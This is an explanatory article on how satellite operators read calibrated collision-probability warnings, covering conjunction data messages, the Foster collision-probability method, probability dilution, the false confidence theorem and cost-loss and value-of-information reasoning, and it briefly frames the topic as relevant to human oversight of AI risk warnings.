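# How operators misread calibrated risk probabilities, and what that implies for AI warnings

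## Close approaches in orbit and the decision an operator faces

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about thirty of them, her forecasts are calibrated. A person can still act badly on a well-calibrated probability. Much depends on what data went into the number and how many earlier warnings were not followed by the event.

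Satellite operators deal every day with warnings about conjunctions, which are predicted close approaches between two objects in orbit. Each warning includes a collision probability (Pc), the computed chance that the two objects will pass closer than their combined size, and the operator usually has a few days to decide whether to move the satellite. People who oversee AI systems face a similar decision when a system reports that an action carries a risk, but they lack the decades of practice that operators have with orbital warnings.

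### Who tracks, who warns and who decides

By April 2026 the world's tracking networks had cataloged more than 40,000 objects, most of them larger than 10 centimeters, and more than 18,000 active satellites were flying in the same space, according to *Collision avoidance*, an overview from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Many operators get their warnings from the US military. Its radars and telescopes observe the objects, and the 18th Space Defense Squadron in California calculates their orbits from the observations. About every eight hours it sends the orbits to the 19th Space Defense Squadron in Virginia, which projects them forward, looks for pairs of objects that come close, and posts the results on a website for operators. *Conjunction Assessment Performance and Operational Comparisons*, by Wolff, Ramos and colleagues, describes this process in detail.

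Most of the sensors are also used for other work. If the data on a piece of debris are poor, an analyst can raise its priority or request observations from more sensors, but weather, geometry or an outage may still prevent an observation, as NASA (2023) explains in its handbook on collision avoidance.

The US Department of Commerce is building a civilian replacement, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). It screens every four hours, twice as often as the military system, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). TraCSS had 35 pilot users in April 2026 and more than 70 by August, but *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026) reported that it was still in the pilot stage. *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites* (Silverstein, 2023) surveys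 the separate tracking networks of the European Union and a China-led group of Asia-Pacific states. SpaceX, which operates the Starlink satellites, also offers other operators a free service, which it expanded in August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026).

The satellite's operator, or a contractor the operator hires, judges how dangerous a conjunction is; neither US squadron does. NASA has a group of analysts for about 80 of its spacecraft. They assess the risk and help plan a maneuver, and each mission's managers decide whether to carry it out (Newman, 2026, *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft*). The trackers and the person who decides therefore tend to work in different organizations, and most of what an operator knows about the quality of the tracking has to come from the message.

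Much of this arrangement took shape after a collision on February 10, 2009, when Iridium 33, a working communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, hit each other nearly 800 kilometers above Siberia at more than 11 kilometers per second. The US military was not routinely screening Iridium's satellites at the time, but it later extended its screening to all operational satellites. SOCRATES, a public service that compared orbits from the coarse public catalog, had listed the pair with a predicted miss distance of 584 meters. But that week's list also included pairs with smaller predicted distances, and nothing distinguished this pair from the others. NASA now advises operators not to use public-catalog orbits to screen for close approaches, because they are too inaccurate.

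### What a warning contains

The accident also changed the form of the warnings. Wolff and colleagues recount that the military's operations center wanted a format that computers could read and that commercial and foreign operators could use, and worked with an international standards body to produce the conjunction data message. The Office of Space Commerce's *Conjunction Data Message (CDM) Specification for Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS)* (2025) defines the dozens of entries in the TraCSS version. The main ones answer the following questions; the values are the specification's examples and do not describe a single real case.

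| Question | Entries in the message |
|---|---|
| When, how close and how fast? | Time of closest approach; miss distance (437 m); relative speed (15,031 m/s) |
| How likely is a collision? | Pc (0.0000037) and the method of calculation; the maximum Pc (0.0012) |
| How uncertain are the positions? | A covariance matrix for each object, marked as calculated or as a default value |
| How much tracking is there? | Observations and sensor tracks available and used; a time range for the last observation |
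| What are the objects? | Payload, rocket body or debris; assumed radius; whether it can maneuver; whom to call |
| Could poor data be lowering the Pc? | A flag reading "robust" or "diluted", and a measure of how strongly |
| How bad would a collision be? | Predicted number of fragments (2,438) |

The maximum Pc in these examples is about 340 times the Pc, so an operator who reads only one of the two entries may get a very different impression from one who reads both. The flag concerns probability dilution, the fall in Pc when position uncertainty grows past a certain point. The message gives only a range of a day or more for the time of the last tracking observation because, as Wolff and colleagues explain, the exact times are withheld for security reasons.

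TraCSS produces a message whenever another object's predicted path enters a box around the satellite, whether or not anyone considers the conjunction dangerous. For orbits whose lowest point is between 500 and 750 kilometers up, the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026) lists the box at 0.4 kilometers vertically and 25 kilometers in each horizontal direction, thousands of times the size of a satellite. The box is large partly so that the operator also learns what else is nearby and where it would be unsafe to move.

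As of 2023, the 19th Space Defense Squadron was producing about 600,000 conjunction messages a day, three times the 2020 rate, according to DLR. Many of them are updates on the same conjunction. The number is probably higher today, judging by how often satellites now maneuver to avoid collisions. DLR counts 144,404 avoidance maneuvers by Starlink satellites between November 2024 and May 2025. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) cites a July 2026 SpaceX filing that reports 207,152 in six months. That is almost one a week for each satellite, as *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reported.

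### From the first message to the last chance to move

For a satellite in low orbit, the first message can arrive about seven days before closest approach if the operator has supplied a predicted trajectory, and about five days before if the screeners work from the catalog alone. In high orbits, it can arrive ten days before. Early predictions are imprecise, especially at low altitude, where drag from the thin upper atmosphere is hard to forecast.

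Each new screening brings another message about the same conjunction, with a new miss distance and a new Pc. In the cases that Wolff and colleagues plot, these numbers barely changed for two well-tracked objects at high altitude that were not maneuvering. In a lower orbit, the miss distance varied much more from one message to the next, and the two US systems disagreed most about a low satellite that could maneuver. Some operators watch the trend as well as the latest value. Starlink's space-safety service groups the messages by event and plots earlier predictions against the newest, so an operator can see how the predicted positions have shifted.

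Newman shows that NASA's process has one decision point where the team begins to plan a maneuver and a second where it decides whether to go ahead. Between the two, someone has to check that the new path is safe, since avoiding one object can put the satellite in the way of another. With screening every eight hours, an operator whose trajectory file just misses one run may wait up to 16 hours for the result, but TraCSS can usually answer a special request within minutes. If the other object is also an active satellite, the two operators must agree on which of them will move, because if both do, they may end up on a worse course than before.

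NASA calls the deadline the "maneuver commitment point", the last moment when an operator can decide to act and still complete the action before closest approach. It comes earlier for less agile satellites. Silverstein points out that a satellite needing several orbits to move clear cannot wait for better measurements, while a more agile one can.

Waiting is very attractive because the risk from most conjunctions drops to a low level as new tracking data come in, and the operator can then cancel the maneuver. But a later maneuver has to be larger to reduce Pc by the same amount. NASA's handbook gives no general rule for this trade-off, and says that practical matters, such as whether staff will be available for a later maneuver, often determine the choice.

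### What a maneuver costs

A maneuver to avoid a collision uses part of a satellite's fixed supply of propellant, leaving less to hold its orbit later. It also interrupts the satellite's normal work, and the team must then restore the satellite to its mission configuration, which DLR counts as a separate stage of the operation. Staff time matters more for some operators than for others. SpaceX lets software decide whether to maneuver, but many organizations keep analysts on call around the clock.

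A maneuver also carries risk. Oktenli notes that it changes the satellite's future conjunctions and may surprise another operator, whose forecasts are out of date until the first operator shares the new path. If a thruster does not fire, or fires too briefly, the original danger may remain and the satellite is no longer on the path its operator announced. NASA therefore asks operators to submit a new trajectory quickly whenever a maneuver does not go as planned.

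### Calibration and discrimination

To weigh these drawbacks against a possible collision, the operator needs a Pc that separates dangerous cases from safe ones. This property is called discrimination, the tendency of a forecaster to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it doesn't. Calibration does not ensure it.

Take 100,000 conjunctions of which 10 would end in a collision if nobody moved. The base rate, meaning how common the event is among all the cases assessed, is 1 in 10,000. One forecaster knows only this and states "1 in 10,000" every time. Another has tracking data, and sorts the same conjunctions into two groups:

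| Forecaster | Stated probability | Conjunctions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| With tracking data | 1 in 100 | 900 | 9 |
| With tracking data | 1 in 99,100 | 99,100 | 1 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, since the collision rate matches the stated probability in every row. But the first gives every conjunction the same probability, which an operator could do without any tracking data, so its forecasts don't show which conjunctions to worry about.

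Collisions are far rarer in reality than in this example. In 2021, analysts traced the break-up of the Chinese satellite YunHai 1-02 to a piece of Russian debris. Silverstein describes the break-up as only the fifth confirmed collision between cataloged objects. When an event is this rare, a forecaster who always gives a tiny probability will come close to calibration with almost no effort.

Calibration also describes a long run of forecasts, so it cannot show whether a single forecast was right. In April 2021, European trackers put the chance of a collision between a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket body at 1 in 5. Silverstein reports that other analysts put it at 1 in 50. Calibrated forecasters with different data could have produced both numbers. The objects missed each other, but a miss was the more likely outcome under either estimate.

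### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a maneuver costs C, that a collision would cost L, and that the maneuver removes the danger completely. If the probability of a collision is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, while moving costs C whatever happens. Moving is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is then the operator's maneuver threshold, the Pc above which the operator moves the satellite. Meteorologists use the same rule to decide, for example, whether to salt a road before a possible frost.

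If a maneuver costs 20,000 dollars in fuel, staff time and lost service, and the satellite is worth 100 million dollars (both figures are invented), the threshold for moving is a Pc of 20,000 / 100,000,000, or 1 in 5,000. The operator should move at a Pc of 1 in 2,000, where the expected loss from staying put is 50,000 dollars, but not at 1 in 20,000, where it is 5,000 dollars.

A maneuver leaves some risk, because NASA recommends cutting the Pc to about 3 percent of the threshold value, not to zero, and some burns fail. If a fraction r of the risk remains after a successful burn, and burns fail with probability f and leave the risk unchanged, the threshold becomes C / [(1 − f)(1 − r)L]. With r at 3 percent and f at 2 percent, the threshold rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 4,750. This change is small compared with the uncertainty in L. An operator who counts the harm that debris would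 do to other satellites might set L ten times higher, which would cut the threshold to a tenth.

The rule can also be used to calculate the dollar value of discrimination. Under the simple version, with the 100,000 conjunctions above, an operator who hears "1 in 10,000" every time never moves, because that probability is below the threshold, and loses ten satellites worth a total of 1 billion dollars. The operator with tracking data moves 900 times at a cost of 18 million dollars and loses one satellite, for a total of 118 million dollars. If a maneuver cost only 5,000 dollars, the threshold would be 1 in 20,000, and the first operator would have to move for every message, at a cost of 500 million dollars. The second operator's total would be 104.5 million dollars.

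Even the better-informed operator will find the experience discouraging. All 900 maneuvers were the right decision by the arithmetic, but in 891 of those cases there would have been no collision without the maneuver.

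## How a collision probability is computed and why poor data can lower it

The cost-loss rule takes Pc as given. Most analysts compute it with a method that Foster and Estes published in 1992 for the Space Shuttle program. Hejduk, Snow and Newman write in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that analysts originally judged a conjunction by its predicted miss distance alone, and had trouble deciding how close was too close. A predicted miss of 200 meters is comfortable if the trackers know both positions to within 10 meters, but worrying if they know them only to within 300 meters. The 1992 method combines the miss distance and its uncertainty into a single probability.

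### From two orbits to one number

The calculation starts from the trackers' projected orbits, which give each object's position and velocity at closest approach. Each projection also includes a covariance matrix, a table that describes how large the errors are likely to be in each direction and whether they tend to occur together.

The errors grow with the length of the projection. According to NASA's *Appendix N. Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024), this is partly because the density of the upper atmosphere depends on solar activity, some of it on parts of the sun that have not yet turned toward the Earth. An object's rotation adds further error because it keeps changing the area the object presents to the thin air. The US military enlarges its covariance matrices to allow for both effects.

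A collision depends only on where one object is relative to the other. The analyst subtracts one position from the other, and the length of the result is the estimated miss distance, D. If the two objects' errors are independent, the analyst can add their covariance matrices. In any one direction, the combined standard deviation is then the square root of the sum of the squares of the two standard deviations, so the object with the worse tracking contributes most of the uncertainty. For example, invented uncertainties of 30 meters for a satellite and 350 meters for a piece of debris combine to 351 meters. An operator therefore gains little from tracking her own satellite very accurately if the other object is badly tracked.

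The analyst also draws a sphere around each object and adds the two radii to get the combined radius, R. A pass counts as a collision if the centers come within R of each other.

Most objects in a conjunction pass each other at more than 10 kilometers per second. The encounter lasts a fraction of a second, so both paths are almost straight and the uncertainty hardly changes. Relative to the debris, the satellite's sphere sweeps out a straight tube, and the two collide if the debris is inside it. The debris's position along the tube affects only the time of impact, so the analyst can ignore that direction and work in the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity, where the tube becomes a circle of radius R.

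The method assumes that position errors follow a normal distribution. On the plane, this distribution looks like a hill with a total volume of 1, highest at the estimated relative position. Pc is the volume above the circle.

### A formula for the simplest case

The calculation is easiest to follow when the position uncertainty, S, is the same in both directions on the plane. Put the satellite at the origin and the estimated position of the debris at a distance D along the x-axis. Then

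Pc = (1/2πS²) ∬ exp(−[(x − D)² + y²]/2S²) dx dy,

where the integral runs over the circle x² + y² ≤ R². If R is small beside S, the height of the hill hardly varies across the circle, and its height at the center, (1/2πS²) · exp(−D²/2S²), is a good stand-in for the average. Multiplying by the circle's area, πR², gives

Pc ≈ (R²/2S²) · exp(−D²/2S²).

As S grows, R²/2S² shrinks, because the same total probability spreads over a larger area and less of it falls on the circle. The exponential grows at the same time, since larger errors make it easier for an estimated miss of D to be a hit in reality. To find the S at which Pc is largest, take the logarithm of Pc, which is a constant minus 2 ln S minus D²/2S², and set its derivative to zero:

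−2/S + D²/S³ = 0, so S = D/√2.

Pc therefore peaks at about 0.37 × (R/D)², when the position uncertainty is about 71 percent of the estimated miss distance.

In the formula, Pc also varies with the square of R, and R is often a guess. *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* (Newman, 2025) gives this as one reason NASA and the US military get different values for the same conjunction. NASA knows the dimensions of its own spacecraft, but the military generally uses default sizes: 5 meters for a satellite, 3 for a rocket body and 1 for debris. Even with known dimensions, the analyst has to choose how to represent an irregular shape. The Hubble Space Telescope fits into a sphere with a radius of 8.1 meters, but a circle with the same area as its median silhouette has a radius of only 4.3 meters, according to *Approaches to Evaluating Probability of Collision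 Uncertainty* (Hejduk and Johnson). Against a very small fragment, the larger radius gives a Pc about 3.5 times as high. The military also often computes the Pc in its messages by integrating over a square drawn around the circle, which is faster but adds about 27 percent when S is large compared with R.

### Low for opposite reasons

Suppose the combined radius is 10 meters and the estimated miss distance is 500 meters. The table shows how Pc changes when only S varies.

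| S | R²/2S² | exp(−D²/2S²) | Pc | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.005 | 0.0000037 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 50 million |
| 200 m | 0.00125 | 0.044 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 18,000 |
| 354 m | 0.0004 | 0.37 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 7,000 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.88 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 23,000 |
| 5,000 m | 0.000002 | 0.995 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 500,000 |

(The approximation is at its worst in the top row, where it is about 3 percent too low.)

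A common threshold for maneuvering is 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. In this example, Pc exceeds it only when S is between about 240 and 590 meters. At 100 meters, the data are good enough to make a collision very unlikely, since the estimate would have to be wrong by about five standard deviations. At 5,000 meters, the debris could be anywhere in a region many kilometers across, and the satellite takes up a tiny part of that region, so Pc is low there too. NASA's analysts follow any case with a Pc above 10⁻⁷, so they would stop following the first case and continue to follow the second. An operator who checks only whether Pc exceeds 10⁻⁴ would treat the two cases the same.

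Hejduk and colleagues call the side of the peak where S is small the robust region, and the side where S is large the dilution region. They illustrate the difference with two cars in a large parking lot. If you know that one car is near the east side and the other near the west side, you can be confident that they are not next to each other. If you know only that both are somewhere in the lot, they are still unlikely to be next to each other, but only because the lot is large, and better information could easily show that they are.

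Salvatore Alfano identified probability dilution in *Relating Position Uncertainty to Maximum Conjunction Probability*, a conference paper from 2003 that appeared in a journal in 2005. He also proposed a way to find how high a diluted Pc might go. The analyst keeps the estimated miss distance and the shape of the uncertainty fixed, shrinks the uncertainty step by step, and records the largest Pc. For the 5,000-meter case above, this maximum is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 74 times the computed Pc.

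Hejduk and colleagues applied the method to two archived NASA conjunctions in the dilution region. In one, the Pc was 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ and the maximum was 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, still well below 10⁻⁴. In the other, the Pc was 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the maximum was 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is above 10⁻⁴. The next Pc could be far lower than the calculated maximum, or even higher, because new tracking data usually move the estimated miss distance and reshape the uncertainty as well as shrinking it. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) warn in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* that dilution creates false confidence, though experts disagree about what an operator should conclude from a diluted Pc.

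### Why Pc rises and then drops

In the week before closest approach, S shrinks because the projection gets shorter and new observations often come in. If the estimated miss distance stays about the same, Pc follows the table from the bottom row up. In this example, it starts at 2 × 10⁻⁶, climbs to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and then falls to 2 × 10⁻⁸.

If the estimated miss distance stays the same as S shrinks, Pc rises slowly to a peak and then falls steeply. When S is four times its value at the peak, Pc is about a sixth of its maximum. When S is a quarter of that value, Pc is about 1/200,000 of its maximum. If the objects were on a collision course, the estimated miss distance would tend to shrink along with S, and Pc would keep rising toward 1.

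An operator may therefore see Pc grow for several days in a conjunction that turns out to be harmless. NASA usually decides whether to maneuver about two days before closest approach, and Hejduk and colleagues point out that S may still be too large then for the case to be in the robust region. The operator then has to decide before the steep fall in Pc that might have made the maneuver unnecessary.

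In real cases, Pc changes less smoothly because each update also changes the estimated miss distance, D. With S at 354 meters, a shift in D from 500 to 900 meters cuts Pc from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and a shift to 300 meters raises it to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. Neither shift in D is large for data that uncertain. Hejduk and Johnson write that when a new message follows a change in the tracking or the atmospheric forecast, the operator may face "essentially a new problem". They advise great caution in reading a trend into successive values.

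S is itself an estimate, and mistakes about it matter most in the robust region. If an analyst believes S is 100 meters when it is really 200, the correct Pc is about 3,000 times the computed one. If the analyst believes S is 5,000 meters when it is really 10,000, the computed Pc is only four times the correct one. A low Pc in the robust region is therefore strong evidence of safety only if the covariance matrices are realistic. To account for this, the French space agency's software recalculates Pc with larger and smaller matrices for each object and shows the results as a colored grid. Hejduk and Johnson describe a case in which the nominal Pc was about 5 × 10⁻⁴, but doubling the scale of either matrix raised it above 10⁻³.

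### The ceiling on Pc

For a given R and S, Pc is highest when D is zero, meaning that the best estimate puts the objects on a direct collision course. The integral then has an exact solution:

Pc = 1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

Whatever the estimated miss distance, the computed collision probability cannot exceed 39 percent when S equals R, 2 percent when S/R = 5, or 0.5 percent when S/R = 10. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) note in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that at S/R = 10, an analyst will always compute at least 99.5 percent confidence that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide.

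Satellites are meters across, while the uncertainties are usually hundreds of meters and can reach kilometers for predictions made more than a week ahead. Balch and colleagues conclude that the ratio of uncertainty to size is usually above ten, except in conjunctions where both objects are extremely well tracked and at least one is fairly large.

When S is much larger than D, Pc is also very close to its ceiling. In the 5,000-meter case, the ceiling is 2.00 × 10⁻⁶ and the Pc for a miss distance of 500 meters is 1.99 × 10⁻⁶. The operator would get practically the same warning whether the best estimate was a direct hit or a miss by half a kilometer. With a combined radius of 10 meters, the ceiling drops below 10⁻⁴ once S exceeds about 707 meters, so Pc can't reach a threshold of 10⁻⁴ at any estimated miss distance. How many real collisions an operator would miss as a result depends on the threshold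 and the quality of the tracking.

### When the assumptions fail

NASA lists four assumptions behind the two-dimensional method. The conditions that break them come from its appendix and from Balch and colleagues.

| Assumption | When it can fail |
|---|---|
| The two objects' errors are independent | Both orbits contain the same error in the forecast of atmospheric density |
| The paths are straight and the uncertainty is constant during the pass | The objects pass slowly, or one is on a sharply curved part of its orbit |
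| Position errors are normally distributed and velocity errors are negligible | There are too few observations, the prediction reaches too far ahead, or the data contain an unnoticed bias |
| The conjunction is a single, brief event | The objects stay close for a long time or meet again on later orbits |

These failures are uncommon. Hall, Baars and Casali tested 1.79 million usable NASA conjunctions from 2021 and 2022 in *A Multistep Probability of Collision Computational Algorithm*. The standard method was sufficient for 94.7 percent of them, and the software passed the rest to slower methods that allow for curved paths and changing uncertainty. Some of those cases did not need the extra work, because the software is designed to be cautious.

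An earlier study, Hall's *Implementation Recommendations and Usage Boundaries for the Two-Dimensional Probability of Collision Calculation*, compared the standard Pc with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw many possible positions for both objects and count how often they collide. Among 43,595 conjunctions, the standard Pc was too low by a factor of at least 2.5 in 22 cases, and by a factor of at least 10 in six of those. The 22 cases amount to about 1 conjunction in 2,000, which Hall notes is higher than the 10⁻⁴ collision probability that NASA treats as high priority. Hall recommends a check that flags suspect cases for a fuller calculation. The check caught all 22 but also flagged about 9 percent of the others.

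The errors can be very large when they occur. NASA describes a pass at about 13 kilometers per second, involving an object on a highly elongated orbit, for which the standard Pc was 15 times too low. Nearly all the risk had built up by eight seconds before closest approach. To see how, suppose the uncertainty is 100 meters in one direction on the plane and 1,250 meters in the other, with R still at 10 meters. Pc is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ if the 500-meter miss lies along the narrow direction and about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, or 250,000 times as much, if it lies along the wide one. The uncertainty turns as the objects move along curved paths, so a few seconds before closest approach its wide direction may line up more closely with the miss, making a collision much more likely.

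In a slow pass, at about 3 meters per second, the standard Pc was too low by a factor of 330. *Showcase and Comparison of Three Methods for Visualizing Near-Earth Satellite Conjunction Events* (White and Baars, 2025) shows another slow pass where it was too low by nearly 19 orders of magnitude, and a fast one where it was too high by almost two. When two satellites meet repeatedly, each Pc may be correct while operators overlook the combined probability. In one of NASA's examples, two satellites met four times in about five hours. Every Pc was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, but after the third meeting the upper limit on the combined probability exceeded 10⁻⁴.

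A fuller calculation can correct most of these errors, but it cannot remove dilution. Balch and colleagues point out that Pc would still fall as uncertainty grew, even if analysts stopped assuming a normal distribution and modeled the satellites' true shapes. The relative positions at which the satellites collide fill a small, bounded region, and that region can contain less of the probability as the probability spreads more widely.

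## What a low probability based on poor data tells an operator

The debris in the earlier example has a position uncertainty of 5,000 meters, an estimated miss distance of 500 meters and a Pc of 1 in 500,000. Experts agree on how to calculate that probability but disagree about what the operator should conclude from it. Some statisticians think it will mislead her and she should use a different measure. NASA's analysts think it supports no firm conclusion about safety but gives her no reason to maneuver. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a description of what someone knows, think a low number is correct for an operator who knows very little, and they think she should try to learn more.

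### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues blame dilution on a confusion between random variation (aleatory uncertainty) and lack of knowledge about something already fixed (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose two satellites are on course to collide, and one has only a faulty thruster that pushes it by a random amount in a random direction. A more variable push gives it a better chance of escape. Recalculating the orbits from worse data also increases the variance, but it doesn't change either satellite's path, so they are in as much danger as before.

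Probabilities also have to add up to 1. If poor data give an analyst little reason to believe in a collision, the rest of the belief goes to "no collision", even though the same data give little reason to believe in that either. Balch and colleagues proved that this problem extends well beyond satellites. In their false confidence theorem, θ is the true value of an unknown quantity, such as the relative position of two objects, and Bel(A) is the belief that a method assigns to the claim that θ lies in a set A. For any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

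Pr[Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α] ≥ p,

where Pr is the probability over all the data that random measurement errors could have produced. With α at 0.001 and p at 0.99, for instance, some false claim will receive at least 99.9 percent belief in at least 99 percent of data sets. The proof is short:

1. The method spreads its belief over the possible values as a probability density. Choose a height η that the peak of this density stays below with probability at least p.
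2. Draw a region B around θ with a volume of α/η. The belief in B cannot exceed its volume times the height of the peak, so it is at most α.
3. Let A be everything outside B. The claim that θ lies in A is false, but because beliefs add up to 1, it receives a belief of at least 1 − α.

The ceiling on Pc is an example. When S is 1,000 meters, a circle with a 45-meter radius can hold at most about 0.1 percent of the probability, so two objects with that combined radius will always look at least about 99.9 percent safe.

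Critics are unimpressed by the proof because it works by making the region small. If you draw a tiny circle around the spot where a raindrop landed, anyone who did not see it land should be almost certain that it landed outside the circle. Martin (2024), who helped prove the theorem, partly agrees. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* calls the existence of such claims "obvious" in a certain sense, and gives this as part of the reason most statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously.

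Carmichael and Williams (2018) point out in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* that what matters is whether people care about the affected claims. They give an example where the region is not small, using a simulated Bayesian analysis of the product of two unknown quantities, each measured once. The true product was 10, but in practically every simulated data set the analysis gave the range from 4 to 16 a probability below 50 percent. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) adds that an analyst generally does not know which claims are affected.

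Martin's partial answer is that, roughly, a claim is vulnerable if the cases that would make it false form a convex set, meaning a shape without dents or holes. "No collision" is such a claim, because the positions that would make it false form a disk. If the true distance between two objects equals S, the standard calculation will always assign more than 60 percent belief to the false claim that they are farther apart than they are.

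An operator can calculate how often dilution would hide a real collision. If two objects are on a direct collision course, the chance that Pc falls below a threshold T is T divided by the ceiling on Pc, which is about R²/2S². Pc is that ceiling times exp(−D²/2S²), and tracking errors make the exponential equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Balch and colleagues used a threshold of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, which was then NASA's threshold for high-risk cases. With that threshold, an operator would recognize 91 percent of direct collision courses when S/R = 10, 65 percent when S/R = 20, and none when S/R exceeds about 34. For a combined radius of 5 meters, the operator would recognize none until S drops below 170 meters.

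Carpenter and colleagues got a similar result by simulating 10,000 predictions for a direct hit, with S at 100 meters and R at 10 meters. Pc was below 1 in 10,000 in 2 percent of them. An operator who thinks a threshold of 1 in 10,000 means missing 1 collision in 10,000 would be wrong by a factor of 200 in this case.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians object that these percentages measure the share of real collisions that get a low Pc, whereas an operator who sees a low Pc wants to know how likely a collision is. In the earlier example of 100,000 conjunctions, the forecaster who always stated 1 in 10,000 gave a low probability to all ten collisions and was still perfectly calibrated. Similarly, if you know nothing about a stranger's birthday, you should be about 99.7 percent sure that it isn't today, even though you will be wrong about everyone whose birthday it is.

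They also reply that the faulty thruster example assumes the satellites are certain to collide, which a real operator doesn't know. If S is already 5,000 meters, a random push of a few hundred meters is about as likely to put her satellite on a collision course as to take it off one, so her Pc hardly changes.

A Bayesian has no reason to prefer bad data. If her assumptions are right, her current estimate of the probability of collision (Pc) equals the average of the estimates she might hold after a new measurement, weighted by their likelihood. So if the measurement will probably lower Pc to almost zero, it must also have a small chance of raising it a lot. A low Pc based on poor data may therefore be correct now and still have a fair chance of being very different after the next measurement.

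This defense works only if the assumptions behind the probability are sound, including those about where the objects were likely to be before anyone tracked them. Elkantassi and Davison raise another objection in *Space Oddity?* (2021). The standard calculation centers the probability distribution on the estimated position, and tracking errors tend to make the estimated miss distance larger than the true one. For a direct hit with S at 100 meters, the root-mean-square estimated miss is 141 meters. They conclude that the usual Pc is a biased estimate, and that dilution is a property of this estimate, not of the true probability. A Bayesian would answer that the operator never knows the true position, so she has to work from the estimate.

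### Why NASA presumes a miss

Hejduk and colleagues sort conjunctions by both the size of Pc and the quality of the data:

| | Pc above threshold | Pc below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Risky | Safe |
| Dilution region | Risky | No conclusion |

In Hejduk and colleagues' parking-lot comparison, "no conclusion" is the case where you know only that both cars are somewhere in the lot. The operator still has to decide whether to maneuver, so Hejduk and colleagues choose a null hypothesis, an assumption that is kept unless the data count strongly enough against it. NASA's null hypothesis is that the objects will miss each other. The operator rejects it and maneuvers only if the Pc is above the threshold, the tracking data are good enough to act on, and solar activity is steady enough for the forecast to hold. Hejduk and colleagues therefore recommend treating a diluted Pc like any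 other when deciding whether to maneuver, even though they do not regard a low one as evidence of safety.

Elkantassi and Davison start from the opposite assumption, presuming a collision, so the data have to show that the satellite is safe. They consider this more suitable for a safety decision, and it fits the usual form of a statistical test, where a small number leads to rejection. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, regard that fit as a matter of aesthetics. They also warn that if engineers add caution at every step, nobody can tell how cautious the final decision is. They would accept a presumption of collision if it did not cause too many unnecessary maneuvers.

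They also object on practical grounds that data too poor to judge a conjunction may be too poor to design a maneuver. The operator would have to move the spacecraft a long way to clear a large region of uncertainty, and might not be able to show that the new path was safer.

NASA's analysts also point out that operators already accept the risk from debris that nobody tracks. In a 2019 study, they used a simulated catalog of 300,000 objects in low orbit that were at least a centimeter across, large enough to disable a satellite. Trackers follow only about 25,000 such objects, which leaves 92 percent untracked. Hejduk and Snow find it inconsistent to demand large maneuvers when the data on an object are poor, but do nothing when there are no data at all. Hejduk and colleagues had made a similar point about Space Fence, a US military radar that was about to start detecting smaller debris. Operators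 would learn about many more conjunctions, but these had been happening all along.

The argument from untracked debris is weaker than the argument from cost. Operators accept the risk from untracked debris because they can do nothing about it, and that risk has little bearing on whether a maneuver they can make is worth its cost. But the cost-loss rule leads to the same conclusion in the 5,000-meter case. For a $100 million satellite, the expected loss from staying put is about $200, which does not justify a $20,000 maneuver but might justify observing the debris again.

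### What a better measurement is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning more before deciding. Suppose acting costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, so the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.001. Two warnings both give a probability of 0.0005. For one of them, no further data can change the probability. For the other, a check that costs 0.1 has a 5 percent chance of raising the probability to 0.01 and will otherwise lower it to 0.

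| What the operator does | Expected cost if the number is fixed | Expected cost if a check could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 1 | 1 |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checks, then decides | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Without a check, the operator should ignore both warnings, because the expected loss of 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5 is less than the cost of acting, which is 1. If a check can't change the probability, it only adds 0.1 to her expected cost. If a check could change it, she pays 0.1 for the check and acts only in the 5 percent of cases where the probability rises, for an expected total of 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15. The information is worth 0.45 before subtracting the cost of the check. She should therefore check only the warning whose probability could change, even though both warnings have the same probability and stakes.

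A check is valuable only if it could change the decision. A check that could move the probability only to 0.0002 or 0.0008 would be worthless, because the operator would do nothing in either case. The result must also arrive before the last chance to act. Otherwise, the operator pays for the check and still bears the whole risk, for a total of 0.6.

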